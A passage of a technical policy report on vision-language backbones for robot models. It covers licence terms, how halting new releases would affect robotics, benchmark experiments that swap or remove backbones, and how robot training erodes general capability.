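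The Gemma terms give Google more power. If a user breaks them, Google can end the agreement, and the user must delete Gemma and every model derived from it. For Physical Intelligence, that would include π0.7. Derived models include those distilled from Gemma, so a developer could not avoid the terms by training a new network on Gemma's outputs. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it has no obvious way to do this to a robot that works offline. A robot maker that obeys the terms can keep using Gemma 3.

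Some of the restrictions create problems for robot makers. Llama 2's acceptable-use policy forbids dangerous uses, including the operation of heavy machinery. Someone who installed OpenVLA on a large industrial arm might break that rule, depending on how a court read it. Llama 3.2's terms bar European companies from building on its image-reading versions, which are the ones a robot would need, although European customers may use a product that contains them.

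The licence can also change between sizes of the same model. ByteDance used the smallest Qwen2.5-VL for its GR-3 robot model in 2025, and a company would need separate permission from Alibaba to sell robots based on that size. The 7-billion-parameter version had no such limit. The newest backbones from Alibaba and Google are their least restricted. Alibaba released every size of Qwen3-VL under Apache 2.0, and Google did the same with Gemma 4 in 2026.

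The clause most relevant to a joint project is in NVIDIA's licence, which lets NVIDIA update the terms to comply with legal and regulatory requirements. Users must then accept the new terms or stop using the model. If a government joined the project and restricted general models, NVIDIA could use this clause to apply the restriction to everyone who had already downloaded Cosmos-Reason2.

### Stopping new releases without recalling old ones

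When a licence ends, the model weights remain on the user's disk. A licensor can sue a company that refuses to delete them, provided the licensor knows who has a copy and a court will hear the case. A joint project backed by law could go further and ban the use of existing weights, but it would also struggle to find every copy, because thousands of people have the popular models and anyone can make another copy in minutes.

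Such a ban would mainly affect law-abiding companies. A robot maker sells physical products, employs engineers and has to satisfy insurers, so a regulator could inspect its machines to find out which backbone they use. Someone who wanted an old Qwen model for a prohibited purpose could keep it on a laptop. The project would gain little safety by taking old backbones from robotics companies, because anyone willing to ignore the ban could still get the same weights.

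New releases are much easier to control. Only a few companies pretrain the VLMs in the table, all in large data centres. A project that included both the United States and China could order them to stop publishing weights. If only the United States joined, American companies would stop getting improved versions of Gemma, Llama and NVIDIA's models, and the main remaining supplier would be Chinese.

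### How quickly the existing stock would age

Robot developers often start from a backbone that is about a year old. The ages below run from the month the backbone was released to the month the robot model appeared.

| Robot model | Backbone | Age of the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, June 2024 | Llama 2, July 2023 | 11 months |
| π0.5, April 2025 | PaliGemma, May 2024 | 11 months |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0, January 2026 | Qwen2.5-VL, January 2025 | 12 months |
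| Xiaomi-Robotics-0, February 2026 | Qwen3-VL (4 billion), October 2025 | 4 months |
| π0.7, April 2026 | Gemma 3, March 2025 | 13 months |

Five well-known models give only a rough idea of the lag, but all five could have come out on schedule even if new backbones had stopped appearing at the start of 2026. Robot makers probably wouldn't notice a halt until a year or more after it began.

Existing models can also improve with further training. Ai2, a non-profit AI institute in Seattle, turned its open Molmo 2 model into Molmo 2-ER by training it on about 3.3 million examples of spatial and physical reasoning. Ai2 reports that the new model averaged 63.8 out of 100 on 13 tests of embodied reasoning, ahead of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The result suggests that a specialised open model can judge a scene better than a much stronger general one, although Ai2 ran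 the comparison itself, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025. After a halt in new releases, robotics companies could continue this kind of work with the models they had, as long as the rules allowed it.

The models available in 2026 would probably remain useful for years for controlling robots' movements, because mugs and doors change slowly and developers can add new products through fine-tuning. Compression like Lee and Han's would also let robots run existing models that were previously too large for them.

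The planner would become outdated sooner, because it has to interpret unusual requests, use software tools and recognize dangerous commands, and general models have been improving quickly at all three. Gemini 4 Argon outperformed ER 2 on disguised unsafe commands within about three months of ER 2's release. A company restricted to old weights might therefore have robots that still move well but fall behind in planning and in recognizing which orders to refuse.

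## Experiments that swap or remove the backbone

Developers commonly assume that a larger backbone makes a robot better at following instructions but takes more compute to run. The *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) describes this trade-off but doesn't test it. Testing it requires changing the backbone while keeping the rest of the robot model the same. Several groups tried this in 2026. Some swapped one VLM for another, some used no VLM, and one attached a robot controller to a general model with 552 billion parameters.

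### Nine VLMs with the same action head

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*VLM4VLA*, 2026) converted nine open VLMs into robot controllers the same way. Each VLM received a camera image and an instruction, followed by one extra token. A small network turned the VLM's output at that token into a short sequence of movements. The token and network together made up less than 1% of the parameters. The team trained all the weights, including the VLM's own, with the same settings for every model. They withheld the joint readings a robot would normally supply, so that success depended on the image and the instruction.

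The experiments tested the controllers in three simulators. In Calvin, a controller trains in three versions of a tabletop scene, then attempts chains of five tasks in a fourth version with different colours. In SimplerEnv, a controller trained on recordings from a real arm is tested in simulation. LIBERO-Long has ten tasks, each with several steps.

| Backbone | Parameters (billions) | Calvin (tasks completed out of 5) | SimplerEnv (%) | LIBERO-Long (%) |
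|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| PaliGemma | 2.9 | 3.51 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.0 | 3.41 | 57.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.8 | 3.86 | 48.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.4 | 3.94 | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.3 | 4.06 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |

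According to the paper's text, Kosmos-2, a 2023 model and the smallest of the nine, scored best on both SimplerEnv and LIBERO-Long. The paper's table, however, shows Qwen3-VL-2B slightly ahead on LIBERO-Long.

A VLM's general ability was a poor guide to how well it controlled a robot. Zhang and colleagues compared the robot scores with the VLMs' scores on general tests in areas such as mathematics, diagrams and video. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the correlation was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on LIBERO-Long. The general scores for Kosmos-2 and the PaliGemma models are rough, because the team used a few specialised tests for them and marked the results down to compensate. Even on Calvin, the correlation mostly reflects a gap between the Qwen models and the other three. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the smallest model did best.

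The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL matched or beat the 30-billion version in all three simulators, so the extra parameters brought no visible benefit. The comparison is a weaker test of size than those totals suggest, because the larger model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters for any one token. The smaller model's four-point lead on SimplerEnv could also be chance, since each score rests on 96 trials. Its nine-point lead on LIBERO-Long is too large to be explained by chance in the 500 trials alone, but it might reflect variation between training runs.

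Some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen team, so they had no obvious motive to find that an older competing model did better than most of their own. The main limitation is that they used no physical robot, because they thought physical trials would be hard to repeat fairly. RT-2 did gain from a larger backbone, but it was tested on real robots with unfamiliar objects and surroundings.

### What a controller gets from pretraining

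The choice of VLM made a modest difference, but having a pretrained one made a large one. Zhang and colleagues retrained three of the controllers from random weights. In another experiment, they started from the pretrained weights and trained everything except the image encoder.

| Backbone | Simulator | All weights trained | Image encoder frozen | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Calvin (out of 5) | 3.86 | 2.86 | 1.38 |
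| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Calvin (out of 5) | 4.06 | 2.82 | 1.77 |
| PaliGemma | Calvin (out of 5) | 3.51 | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | SimplerEnv (%) | 48.0 | 24.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SimplerEnv (%) | 46.8 | 25.5 | 18.2 |
| PaliGemma | SimplerEnv (%) | 55.3 | 13.3 | 14.5 |

As in RT-2's from-scratch test, the size of these networks probably exaggerates the drop.

Freezing the image encoder caused a surprisingly large drop in performance. PaliGemma with a frozen encoder did worse than PaliGemma trained from random weights. With its encoder frozen, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still had 7.6 billion trainable parameters, yet it did much worse than the fully trained 3-billion-parameter model. Freezing the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each input word, made almost no difference.

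One possible explanation is that VLMs learn from photographs and cope badly with simulated images. To test this, the team first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict the movements in real-robot recordings, written as FAST tokens. They then froze the image encoder and trained the controller as usual. Success on SimplerEnv rose from 27.6% to 45.7%. When they also froze the encoder during the extra stage, success was only 28.0%. The recordings contained real photographs, so the encoder had learned something about control, not just what a simulator looks like. Grasping a mug requires knowing exactly where the edge of its handle is, which probably isn't necessary for describing it.

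Training a VLM to answer more questions about physical space did not have this effect. The researchers tested seven versions of Qwen2.5-VL with extra training on skills such as pointing at objects, judging distances and generating depth maps. One version improved by about 20% at pointing, but all seven did slightly worse than the original on Calvin, by 0.01 to 0.18 tasks out of five. This counts against using an embodied reasoning model as the backbone of a controller, though not against using one as a planner.

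Preparing the backbone specifically for control looks more promising. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes VLAct, a method that further pretrains the backbone for robotics. Its developers changed only the backbone's weights, keeping the action head, robot data and training budget the same, and reported gains of 7.6 to 21.4 points. They used public data and 16 processors.

### Three backbones on a real robot

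GigaAI, a Chinese company, compared VLMs on physical robots before choosing one for its GigaBrain-0.7 model. *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the following success rates. The sizes include the action expert.

| Backbone | Size of the whole model (billions) | Tidying a desk | Picking fruit | Folding a shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.5 | 50% | 88% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 5 | 60% | 12% | 0% |
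| Gemma 4 | 8.5 | 100% | 92% | 0% |

The company kept PaliGemma 2, the oldest and smallest of the three, because it was the only one that ever folded a shirt.

These figures do not show whether size matters. The models received images of different resolutions, and Gemma 4 had an easier version of the desk task, with objects in a narrower range of positions. The team typically ran only 10 to 20 trials per task, so a score of 30% may mean three shirts out of ten. Ye and colleagues say that this was not a controlled study of size. Still, a newer and larger VLM gave no consistent advantage here either, and Qwen3.5's 12% at picking fruit suggests that a strong general model can transfer badly.

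How the developers connected the action expert to the VLM mattered at least as much. In the design they chose, the expert exchanges information with PaliGemma 2 at every layer. When the expert received only the VLM's final output, success fell from 50% to 20% on the desk task, from 88% to 40% on the fruit task and from 30% to zero on the shirt task. A low success rate can therefore result from an unsuitable connection even when the VLM itself is a good backbone.

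### When the scene gives away the task

A VLM should help a robot most with understanding instructions. Some standard tests barely measure this, because a robot can guess the task from the objects in front of it. If every training scene with a closed cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", the model can learn to open cabinets whenever it sees them, without using the instruction.

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem by training a Qwen3-VL-4B-based controller on camera images alone, with the instruction hidden, and comparing it with the normal version.

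| Test | Instruction hidden (%) | Instruction given (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tabletop tasks | 44.6 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| LIBERO-Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |

LIBERO-Goal is different because all ten of its tasks start from the same arrangement of objects. A bowl could go in the drawer or on the stove, and the robot can only tell which from the instruction. The robot was right almost exactly 10% of the time, the rate expected from picking one of the ten tasks at random.

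The paper explains this with an inequality from information theory:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the information that the instruction ℓ and the action a share once the camera view v is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction given that view. With ten equally likely tasks in one scene, that uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If every scene has only one possible task, the uncertainty is zero, so the model cannot learn from the training data to connect words with movements.

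This weakens part of the evidence from VLM4VLA. A controller can score 86% on LIBERO-Long without being given the instructions, so a VLM that understands language better would gain little on that test. The same caution applies to other robot models' high LIBERO scores. The SimplerEnv results are stronger evidence, because the version without instructions had close to zero success there, and VLM4VLA found no link between general ability and control on that test either.

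Lian and colleagues also tried to correct the problem in training. Their method makes two predictions from the same VLM, one from the image alone and one from the image and the instruction, and rewards internal representations of the action that make the instruction easier to recover. On SimplerEnv, it raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% with the same backbone. The best and worst of the nine VLMs that Zhang and colleagues compared differed by about 16 points on that simulator, so the change in training achieved a good part of what one might hope to gain by choosing a better VLM.

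### Two encoders instead of a VLM

A robot controller has no use for most of what lets a VLM write paragraphs of text. In *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026) replaced the VLM with two smaller pretrained networks, DINOv3 for the camera images and NeoBERT for the instruction. Only the action head, which has 107 million parameters, combines their outputs. The researchers call this the Decoupled Embodiment Model (DEM).

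NeoBERT is an encoder, which converts a sentence into numbers but does not generate text. The robot runs it once when an instruction arrives and stores the result, whereas a typical VLA processes the instruction again every time it generates new movements.

The action head also saves time. Where π0's flow matching takes ten small steps, DEM's variant, MeanFlow, needs only one, because the network learns the average direction over a stretch of the path from noise to movement:

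u = 1/(t − r) × ∫ v(τ) dτ, from r to t

Here v is the direction at a single moment, and time runs from 0 at the finished movement to 1 at pure noise. Over the whole path, r is 0 and t is 1, so the finished movement equals the noise minus u. If the random number is −1.4 and the right value is 0.6, a network that outputs −2 for u produces the right value in one step.

Sun and colleagues trained DEM and seven other robot models on the same 18 kitchen tasks in RoboCasa, with 500 demonstrations per task. The tests used instruction wording and kitchen layouts that had not appeared in training. The table shows DEM and four of the others, with the time and energy each needed for one forward pass on the same graphics processor.

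| Model | Parameters (billions) | Success (%) | Time (milliseconds) | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEM | 0.4 | 55.6 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.0 | 56.9 | 51.8 | 13.7 |
| π0.5 | 3.6 | 54.6 | 103.3 | 31.7 |
| OpenVLA | 7.5 | 41.7 | 118.0 | 45.1 |
| Octo | 0.2 | 25.6 | 35.0 | 4.9 |

The difference between DEM and GR00T is within the margin of error. Results were similar on a physical robot, where GR00T succeeded in 102 of 150 attempts at three furniture-assembly tasks, DEM in 99 and π0.5 in 95.

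The team then swapped the encoders one at a time. Without any instruction, success was 11.3%, so these tasks require language. BERT, a language encoder from the late 2010s, raised it to 47.8%, and NeoBERT raised it to 55.6%. The 2.6-billion-parameter language model from PaliGemma 2 did no better than NeoBERT, which has 222 million parameters. On the vision side, freezing DINOv3 cut success from 55.6% to 32.6%. This agrees with VLM4VLA's finding that training the image encoder is crucial, although the two groups used different models and simulators.

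Every task in DEM's tests also appeared in its training data. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test unfamiliar objects, new tasks or new combinations of instructions, where a VLM's benefits might justify its size. They also trained each model only once. Like RT-1's results on familiar tasks, the comparison suggests only that robots can do without a VLM when repeating tasks they already know.

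A joint project could easily exempt a company that used DEM. The company would still rely on large-scale pretraining through DINOv3 and NeoBERT, but neither model can write code or answer a question about chemistry.

### Policies with under 50 million parameters

*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller model, CoRP, with 48.9 million parameters. It combines a small version of DINOv2 with a tiny language encoder and one layer of action generation. CoRP averaged 97.0% on four LIBERO suites, compared with 96.9% for π0.5 and 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, which has over 140 times as many parameters.

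LIBERO may be too easy to show what a large model adds. Sun and colleagues mention a policy called MINERVA that reached 95.1% with 540,000 parameters. It receives a task number instead of an instruction, so it has no language ability.

CoRP's developers also tested it on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks. CoRP's success rate was 75.8% in plain scenes and 73.4% in scenes with random visual changes, compared with published results of 43.0% and 43.8% for π0.5. Removing the language encoder raised CoRP's success rate by nearly three percentage points in both settings. But each scene makes the task obvious without the instruction, as in most of LIBERO, so these results are not evidence that a tiny language encoder is enough for a household robot.

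The experiments are more informative about vision. CoRP's LIBERO average dropped to 78.1% with a randomly initialised image encoder and to 77.2% with a pretrained but frozen one. Another version used ResNet-34, a network pretrained to classify photographs. It could identify the correct task every time on LIBERO-Goal but completed only 37%. Chen and colleagues conclude that weak small policies mostly lack fine visual detail, not knowledge of what to do.

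CoRP also ran on physical two-armed robots after pretraining on more than 10,000 hours of its developers' own recordings. It placed a spoon in a bowl in nine of ten attempts and kept working when someone moved a cup it was reaching for. The paper specifies ten trials per task but reports a result of 12 out of 12 for picking up the cup, and for inserting a charger it mentions two completed trials without a clear total. A small policy can evidently control a real robot, but the trials don't show how it compares with a VLA because they had no comparison model.

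### Backbones that predict video

A pretrained video-generation model may suit robots better than a VLM. It learns how scenes change from large numbers of clips, such as how water falls when someone tips a jug or how a towel creases where a hand grips it. A VLM trained mostly on still images and captions has fewer examples of such changes to learn from.

The difficulty is turning predicted pictures into motor commands. An early system called UniPi generated a video of the task and then computed which movements would take the robot from one frame to the next. Another network can learn this second step, called inverse dynamics, from recordings of both video and movements.

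NVIDIA's DreamZero instead generates future video frames and the robot's movements together. It learned from robot recordings which movements go with which frames, so if the predicted frames show the gripper closing around a cup, the generated movements should close the gripper.

Cosmos Policy, also built on pretrained video models, predicts a third quantity, the value of the situation that an action would lead to. The robot's software can use this to plan by comparing several possible actions and choosing the one with the best predicted outcome. Generating video is slow, but Ye and colleagues note that GigaWorld-Policy, from their own company, learns from predicted video during training and can skip generating it when the robot is working.

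Cosmos Policy's published average on LIBERO is 98.5%, only slightly above CoRP's. The models' scores differ more on RoboTwin. Chen and colleagues collected the figures below, except CoRP's, from several papers, so the training methods differ.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | RoboTwin, plain scenes (%) | RoboTwin, randomised scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motus, with pretraining | 8.0 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
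| GigaWorld-Policy | 11.4 | 86.4 | 85.0 |
| Motus, without pretraining | 8.0 | 77.6 | 77.0 |
| CoRP | 0.05 | 75.8 | 73.4 |
| π0.5 | 3.3 | 43.0 | 43.8 |

The two versions of Motus are the most useful comparison because they are the same size. Pretraining added 10 to 11 points, and without it the model was barely better than CoRP, which is 160 times smaller. Since RoboTwin hardly tests language, video pretraining probably helped with the physical side of the tasks.

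Whether a video backbone is less general than a VLM depends on which abilities matter. It can represent almost any everyday scene, and its owner could use it to fake footage or generate training data for other robots. But a model that outputs only frames and movements cannot write software or explain how to make a toxin. By this report's definition of general capability, it is much less general than a VLM of similar size, and a joint project could treat it less strictly.

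That would not hold for every model described as a "video" model. Motus combines its video generator with a vision-language component, and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 is meant to handle many kinds of input and output in one model. A regulator would have to check what each model can produce. Rules based only on training size might also restrict a large video model that poses little of the danger the project was set up to control.

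### A robot with a 552-billion-parameter backbone

The strongest evidence for large backbones comes from *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It attached the same type of action head to six general models, from 2-billion-parameter VLMs to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a mixture of experts with 552 billion parameters. Every backbone was frozen, and only the action side was trained. The table shows four of the six models. LIBERO-PRO changes the objects or surroundings after training, and the other columns vary the number of demonstrations per task.

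| Backbone | LIBERO-PRO (%) | LIBERO-Goal, 5 demonstrations (%) | LIBERO-Goal, 50 (%) | LIBERO-Long, 5 (%) | LIBERO-Long, 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion | 23.3 | 39.4 | 85.6 | 24.0 | 82.4 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 8 billion | 31.3 | 60.6 | 88.6 | 40.0 | 87.2 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 32 billion | 30.1 | 61.2 | 95.2 | 37.6 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552 billion | 45.1 | 77.4 | 95.4 | 62.2 | 86.8 |

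With five demonstrations, the largest backbone was far ahead on both suites. LIBERO-Goal is the suite that cannot be solved without the instruction, so the advantage there does not come only from recognizing the scene. With 50 demonstrations, the lead had almost vanished. A stronger backbone could therefore save a robot maker from collecting some demonstrations, which is among the most expensive work in robotics. In RoboCasa kitchens unlike those in training, however, the large model's lead over the best smaller one grew with more data, from about five points with 30 demonstrations per task to nine with 100.

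The researchers also tested three models on a real two-armed robot that had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it in. With the charger near its usual starting place, the DeepSeek version succeeded nine times out of ten and the 2-billion Cosmos version four times. If the two were equally good, luck would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. The frozen VLM from π0.5, which has only about 3 billion parameters but had already been trained on large amounts of robot data, succeeded eight times. When the team moved the charger or the power strip, the DeepSeek version succeeded eight times out of 15, the Cosmos version five times and the π0.5 version seven times. These results suggest that robot data made up for most of the difference in size.

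It is unclear whether size explains the results. The comparison includes no models between 32 and 552 billion parameters, and the largest model comes from a different developer and received more than twice as many tokens per observation. From 2 to 32 billion parameters, LIBERO-PRO scores did not rise steadily, and Qwen3-VL's score fell from 29.3% to 22.8%.

Freezing the backbones also complicates the comparison. VLM4VLA found that small VLMs do much worse with a frozen image encoder, and most robot developers would not use them that way. CoRP, with all its weights trained, scores 97.0% on LIBERO, compared with 96.1% for the DeepSeek version, and 94.4% on LIBERO-Long, compared with 90.2%. The two teams used different training methods, so these results don't prove that the small model is better, but they do suggest that training a small model's own weights can work as well as using a very large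 frozen backbone, at least on tasks the robot trained for.

Like GR00T N1.5, the system built by Yu and colleagues provides evidence that a frozen backbone can work. Their system uses a 32-layer action head. It took 216 milliseconds to generate a set of movements on four data-centre processors, or 384 milliseconds on the real robot. That is fast enough for inserting a charger, because the robot carries out several movements from each set.

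### General models at the controls

A frontier model can now also move a robot with no robot-specific training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can take in camera images, output the gripper's next position and correct its errors after seeing the result. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that the model beat existing methods by substantial margins on manipulation and navigation tests. It did especially well when testers allowed more steps than usual, because it could detect a failed grasp and try something else. It was worse at setting joint angles directly than at giving gripper positions.

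This is the clearest sign that better general models help with open-ended and lengthy tasks, but using them this way takes a huge amount of time and computation. Galbot, a Chinese robotics company whose researchers also worked on ScaleVLA, measured both in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). In one test, 30 seconds of simulated walking required 250 calls to Astra, averaging almost 40 seconds each. The calls took about two and three-quarter hours in total, and the simulator had to keep pausing for them. On RoboDojo, a set of difficult manipulation tasks, direct control used about 23 million tokens per attempt.

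Astra worked better when a VLA handled the movements. Astra corrected the choice of target and moved the arm into a good starting position, then π0.5 took over. The pair succeeded in 48% of attempts on part of RoboDojo. VLAct, one of the stronger VLAs, scores 7.6% on RoboDojo and ranks sixth, although the two figures cover different selections of tasks. Pairing Astra with π0.5 also cut token use by nearly half compared with direct control, to about 12 million per attempt. Astra on its own still had difficulty coordinating the fingers of a robot hand.

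A cheaper arrangement is to let the general model write a skill that the robot can reuse. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), Astra controlled a small robot that pressed an elevator button. Without being asked, Astra wrote a short program that used camera feedback to guide the arm. Giving Astra experience from simulation halved the average time on the real robot, though the study included only 12 real trials. Pressing a button is a very simple task, but with this arrangement, as with Argon's simulations, a robot maker would need the frontier model mainly during development.

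## What general capability remains in a robot model

GPT-6 Astra controlled robots as an ordinary general model and kept all its other abilities. A VLA usually loses more of its general abilities in learning control, because robot training changes the weights its backbone uses to answer questions. Some VLAs can no longer produce a readable sentence. How much a VLA loses, and whether the loss is permanent, affects what someone could gain by obtaining one.

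### How robot training damages a backbone

Training a vision-language model to control a robot can make it lose abilities it already had, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The training program adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error in its predicted movements. The same weights help the model name a bottle or read a sign, but the program doesn't measure those abilities, so the adjustments can unintentionally destroy them.

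*Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that π0 scored close to zero on general questions and tended to repeat the word fragment "increa". *PriorVLA* (2026) describes a pretrained robot model that could still answer simple questions about pictures. Its answers became unreadable after all its weights were trained further on particular robot tasks.

In *ChatVLA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of training data affects how much general ability a model keeps. They trained Qwen2-VL, a 2-billion-parameter VLM from Alibaba, in three ways. With robot data alone, it scored zero on all six image-and-language tests. When the robot data also included written reasoning about each task, the model kept some ability, although the reasoning followed a fixed template. It kept the most when the team added ordinary image-text pairs, one for every three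 robot examples. But that version did much worse on real robots, which the researchers attribute to the two kinds of task competing for the same weights.

*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) examined which knowledge disappears by comparing OpenVLA with its Prismatic backbone in simulated scenes. Each scene contained several boards, each showing a symbol. The backbone had to say whether it could see a particular board and where it was, while OpenVLA had to put a carrot on that board. The table gives success rates in percent.

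| Concept on the board | Prismatic backbone | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69 | 69 |
| Odd or even number | 45 | 43 |
| Laundry symbol | 37 | 30 |
| Shape | 59 | 40 |
| Traffic sign | 48 | 29 |
| Arrow direction | 47 | 26 |
| Weather icon | 62 | 32 |
| Public information sign | 62 | 24 |

OpenVLA could still recognise colours, probably because robot instructions often mention them, while demonstrations rarely involve weather icons. The backbone could answer "left", "centre" or "right", while OpenVLA had to move the robot, so some of OpenVLA's failures may have been in movement, although the researchers chose an object that the robot could reliably grasp. If each scene had three boards, OpenVLA did no better than chance on traffic signs and weather icons.

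Researchers also disagree about whether VLAs forget earlier robot tasks when they learn new ones. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports little forgetting. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports severe forgetting on real recordings and argues that earlier tests gave models information about future tasks. Neither result settles how much general capability remains, because a robot could remember how to fold towels and still lose the ability to discuss a photograph.

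### Four ways to preserve general ability

The oldest remedy is RT-2's co-fine-tuning, which mixes general data into the robot training. The program then minimises a combined error:

L = L_robot + λ L_general

The constant λ sets how much the general examples count in the training error. A change that improves a grasp but ruins the model's captions now increases the part of the error that comes from those examples. Physical Intelligence's knowledge insulation also trains on general examples, and it blocks the action expert's gradients from reaching the vision-language backbone.

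*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) compares its model with the original Qwen3-VL backbone on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images. The backbone scored 51.7. The model scored 46.2 after robot training that included general data, and zero after robot training without it. On ERQA, the test of physical reasoning, the model trained with general data scored 40.8, slightly above the backbone's 40.0.

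Mixing general data into robot training doesn't always preserve general capability. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained the same backbone on equal amounts of robot and general data, and its general scores still fell steeply. π0.5 was also trained partly on general data, but the Xiaomi team measured its MMMU score at only 19.9. The teams used different data and training schedules, and their results do not isolate the cause.

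Low-rank adaptation, which OpenVLA's developers used to save computing power, can also limit forgetting. It leaves a layer's weights W unchanged and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.8% as many. This limits how far robot training can move the model from its original behaviour.

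Such a small correction may not be enough if the robot data looks nothing like the backbone's earlier training data. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote robot movements as ordinary text. Their model, VLM2VLA, generates an instruction equivalent to "move forward by 4.2 centimeters" where RT-2 would use a bin number. Before any robot training, the Gemma 3 backbone assigned far higher probability to such phrases than to the rare tokens that many VLAs use for actions.

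The fourth approach is to freeze part of the model. In earlier experiments, freezing the whole backbone or its image encoder often ruined control. When Kachaev and colleagues froze OpenVLA's encoder, success rates fell to between 1% and 5%. Yu and colleagues avoided this by using two copies of the VLM. They froze one and trained the other to control the robot, giving the trained copy access to the frozen copy's internal values at every layer. The finished robot model therefore contains the original backbone with its general capability intact.

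*A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines two of these methods in the model nanoAstra. The model writes actions as short text commands such as "gripper open", and 37% of the tokens it was trained to predict came from general data. A prompt describes the robot and the permitted commands. Without it, nanoAstra answers questions as an ordinary VLM would.

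The table compares MMMU scores before and after robot training.

| Robot model | Backbone | How it was trained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0, test version | Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | robot data only | 51.7 | 0.0 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | mixed data | 51.7 | 46.2 |
| ChatVLA | Qwen2-VL, 2 billion | robot data first, then mixed; partly separate weights | 41.1 | 37.4 |
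| VLM2VLA | Gemma 3, 12 billion | low-rank adaptation, actions as text | 46.0 | 42.7 |

The last three models kept about nine-tenths of their backbones' scores. That fraction slightly overstates how much capability they kept, because most MMMU questions are multiple choice and guessing would score roughly 25 points. Counting only the points above 25, they kept between 77% and 84%.

Xiaomi's figure also comes from an intermediate stage of training. When the company adapts the model to a particular job, it may unfreeze the VLM and train the whole model on movements alone. The version that folds towels could therefore retain less general capability than the version that was tested.

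### Why a better robot may keep more of the general model

Robot makers want to preserve a model's general ability because a robot that loses it may also stop understanding instructions. *Mantis* (2025) gives this as a reason for protecting the links between words and images that a VLM learned in pretraining.

Hancock and colleagues tested VLM2VLA on a real robot arm. They gave it instructions in Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi to pick up a carrot, using languages that did not appear in its robot training, and placed other objects nearby so that the scene alone did not reveal the task. VLM2VLA did significantly better than OpenVLA. It also succeeded in 60% of attempts to pick up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a Pokémon character. OpenVLA was the best at picking up a carrot when instructed in English, a task like those in its robot data.

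VLM2VLA has a different backbone from OpenVLA, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of forgetting. As a control, the team trained a second version of VLM2VLA that wrote its actions in rare tokens. This version kept its general knowledge just as well, scoring 45.9 on MMMU, but succeeded only 30% of the time on the Ash Ketchum task. General knowledge helped the robot only if the training also connected that knowledge to movement.

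Yu and colleagues provide better evidence, because they added a frozen copy of the backbone to an otherwise similar controller. On SimplerEnv, the success rate rose from 52.5% to 58.4% with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, and from about 55% to 65% with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Size alone probably doesn't explain these gains. The second copy roughly doubles the model's size, but a single 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL reached only 56.3%.

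LangForce, the method that made instructions easier to recover from a robot's actions, provides similar evidence. Lian and colleagues report that it improved control and preserved the backbone's conversational ability.

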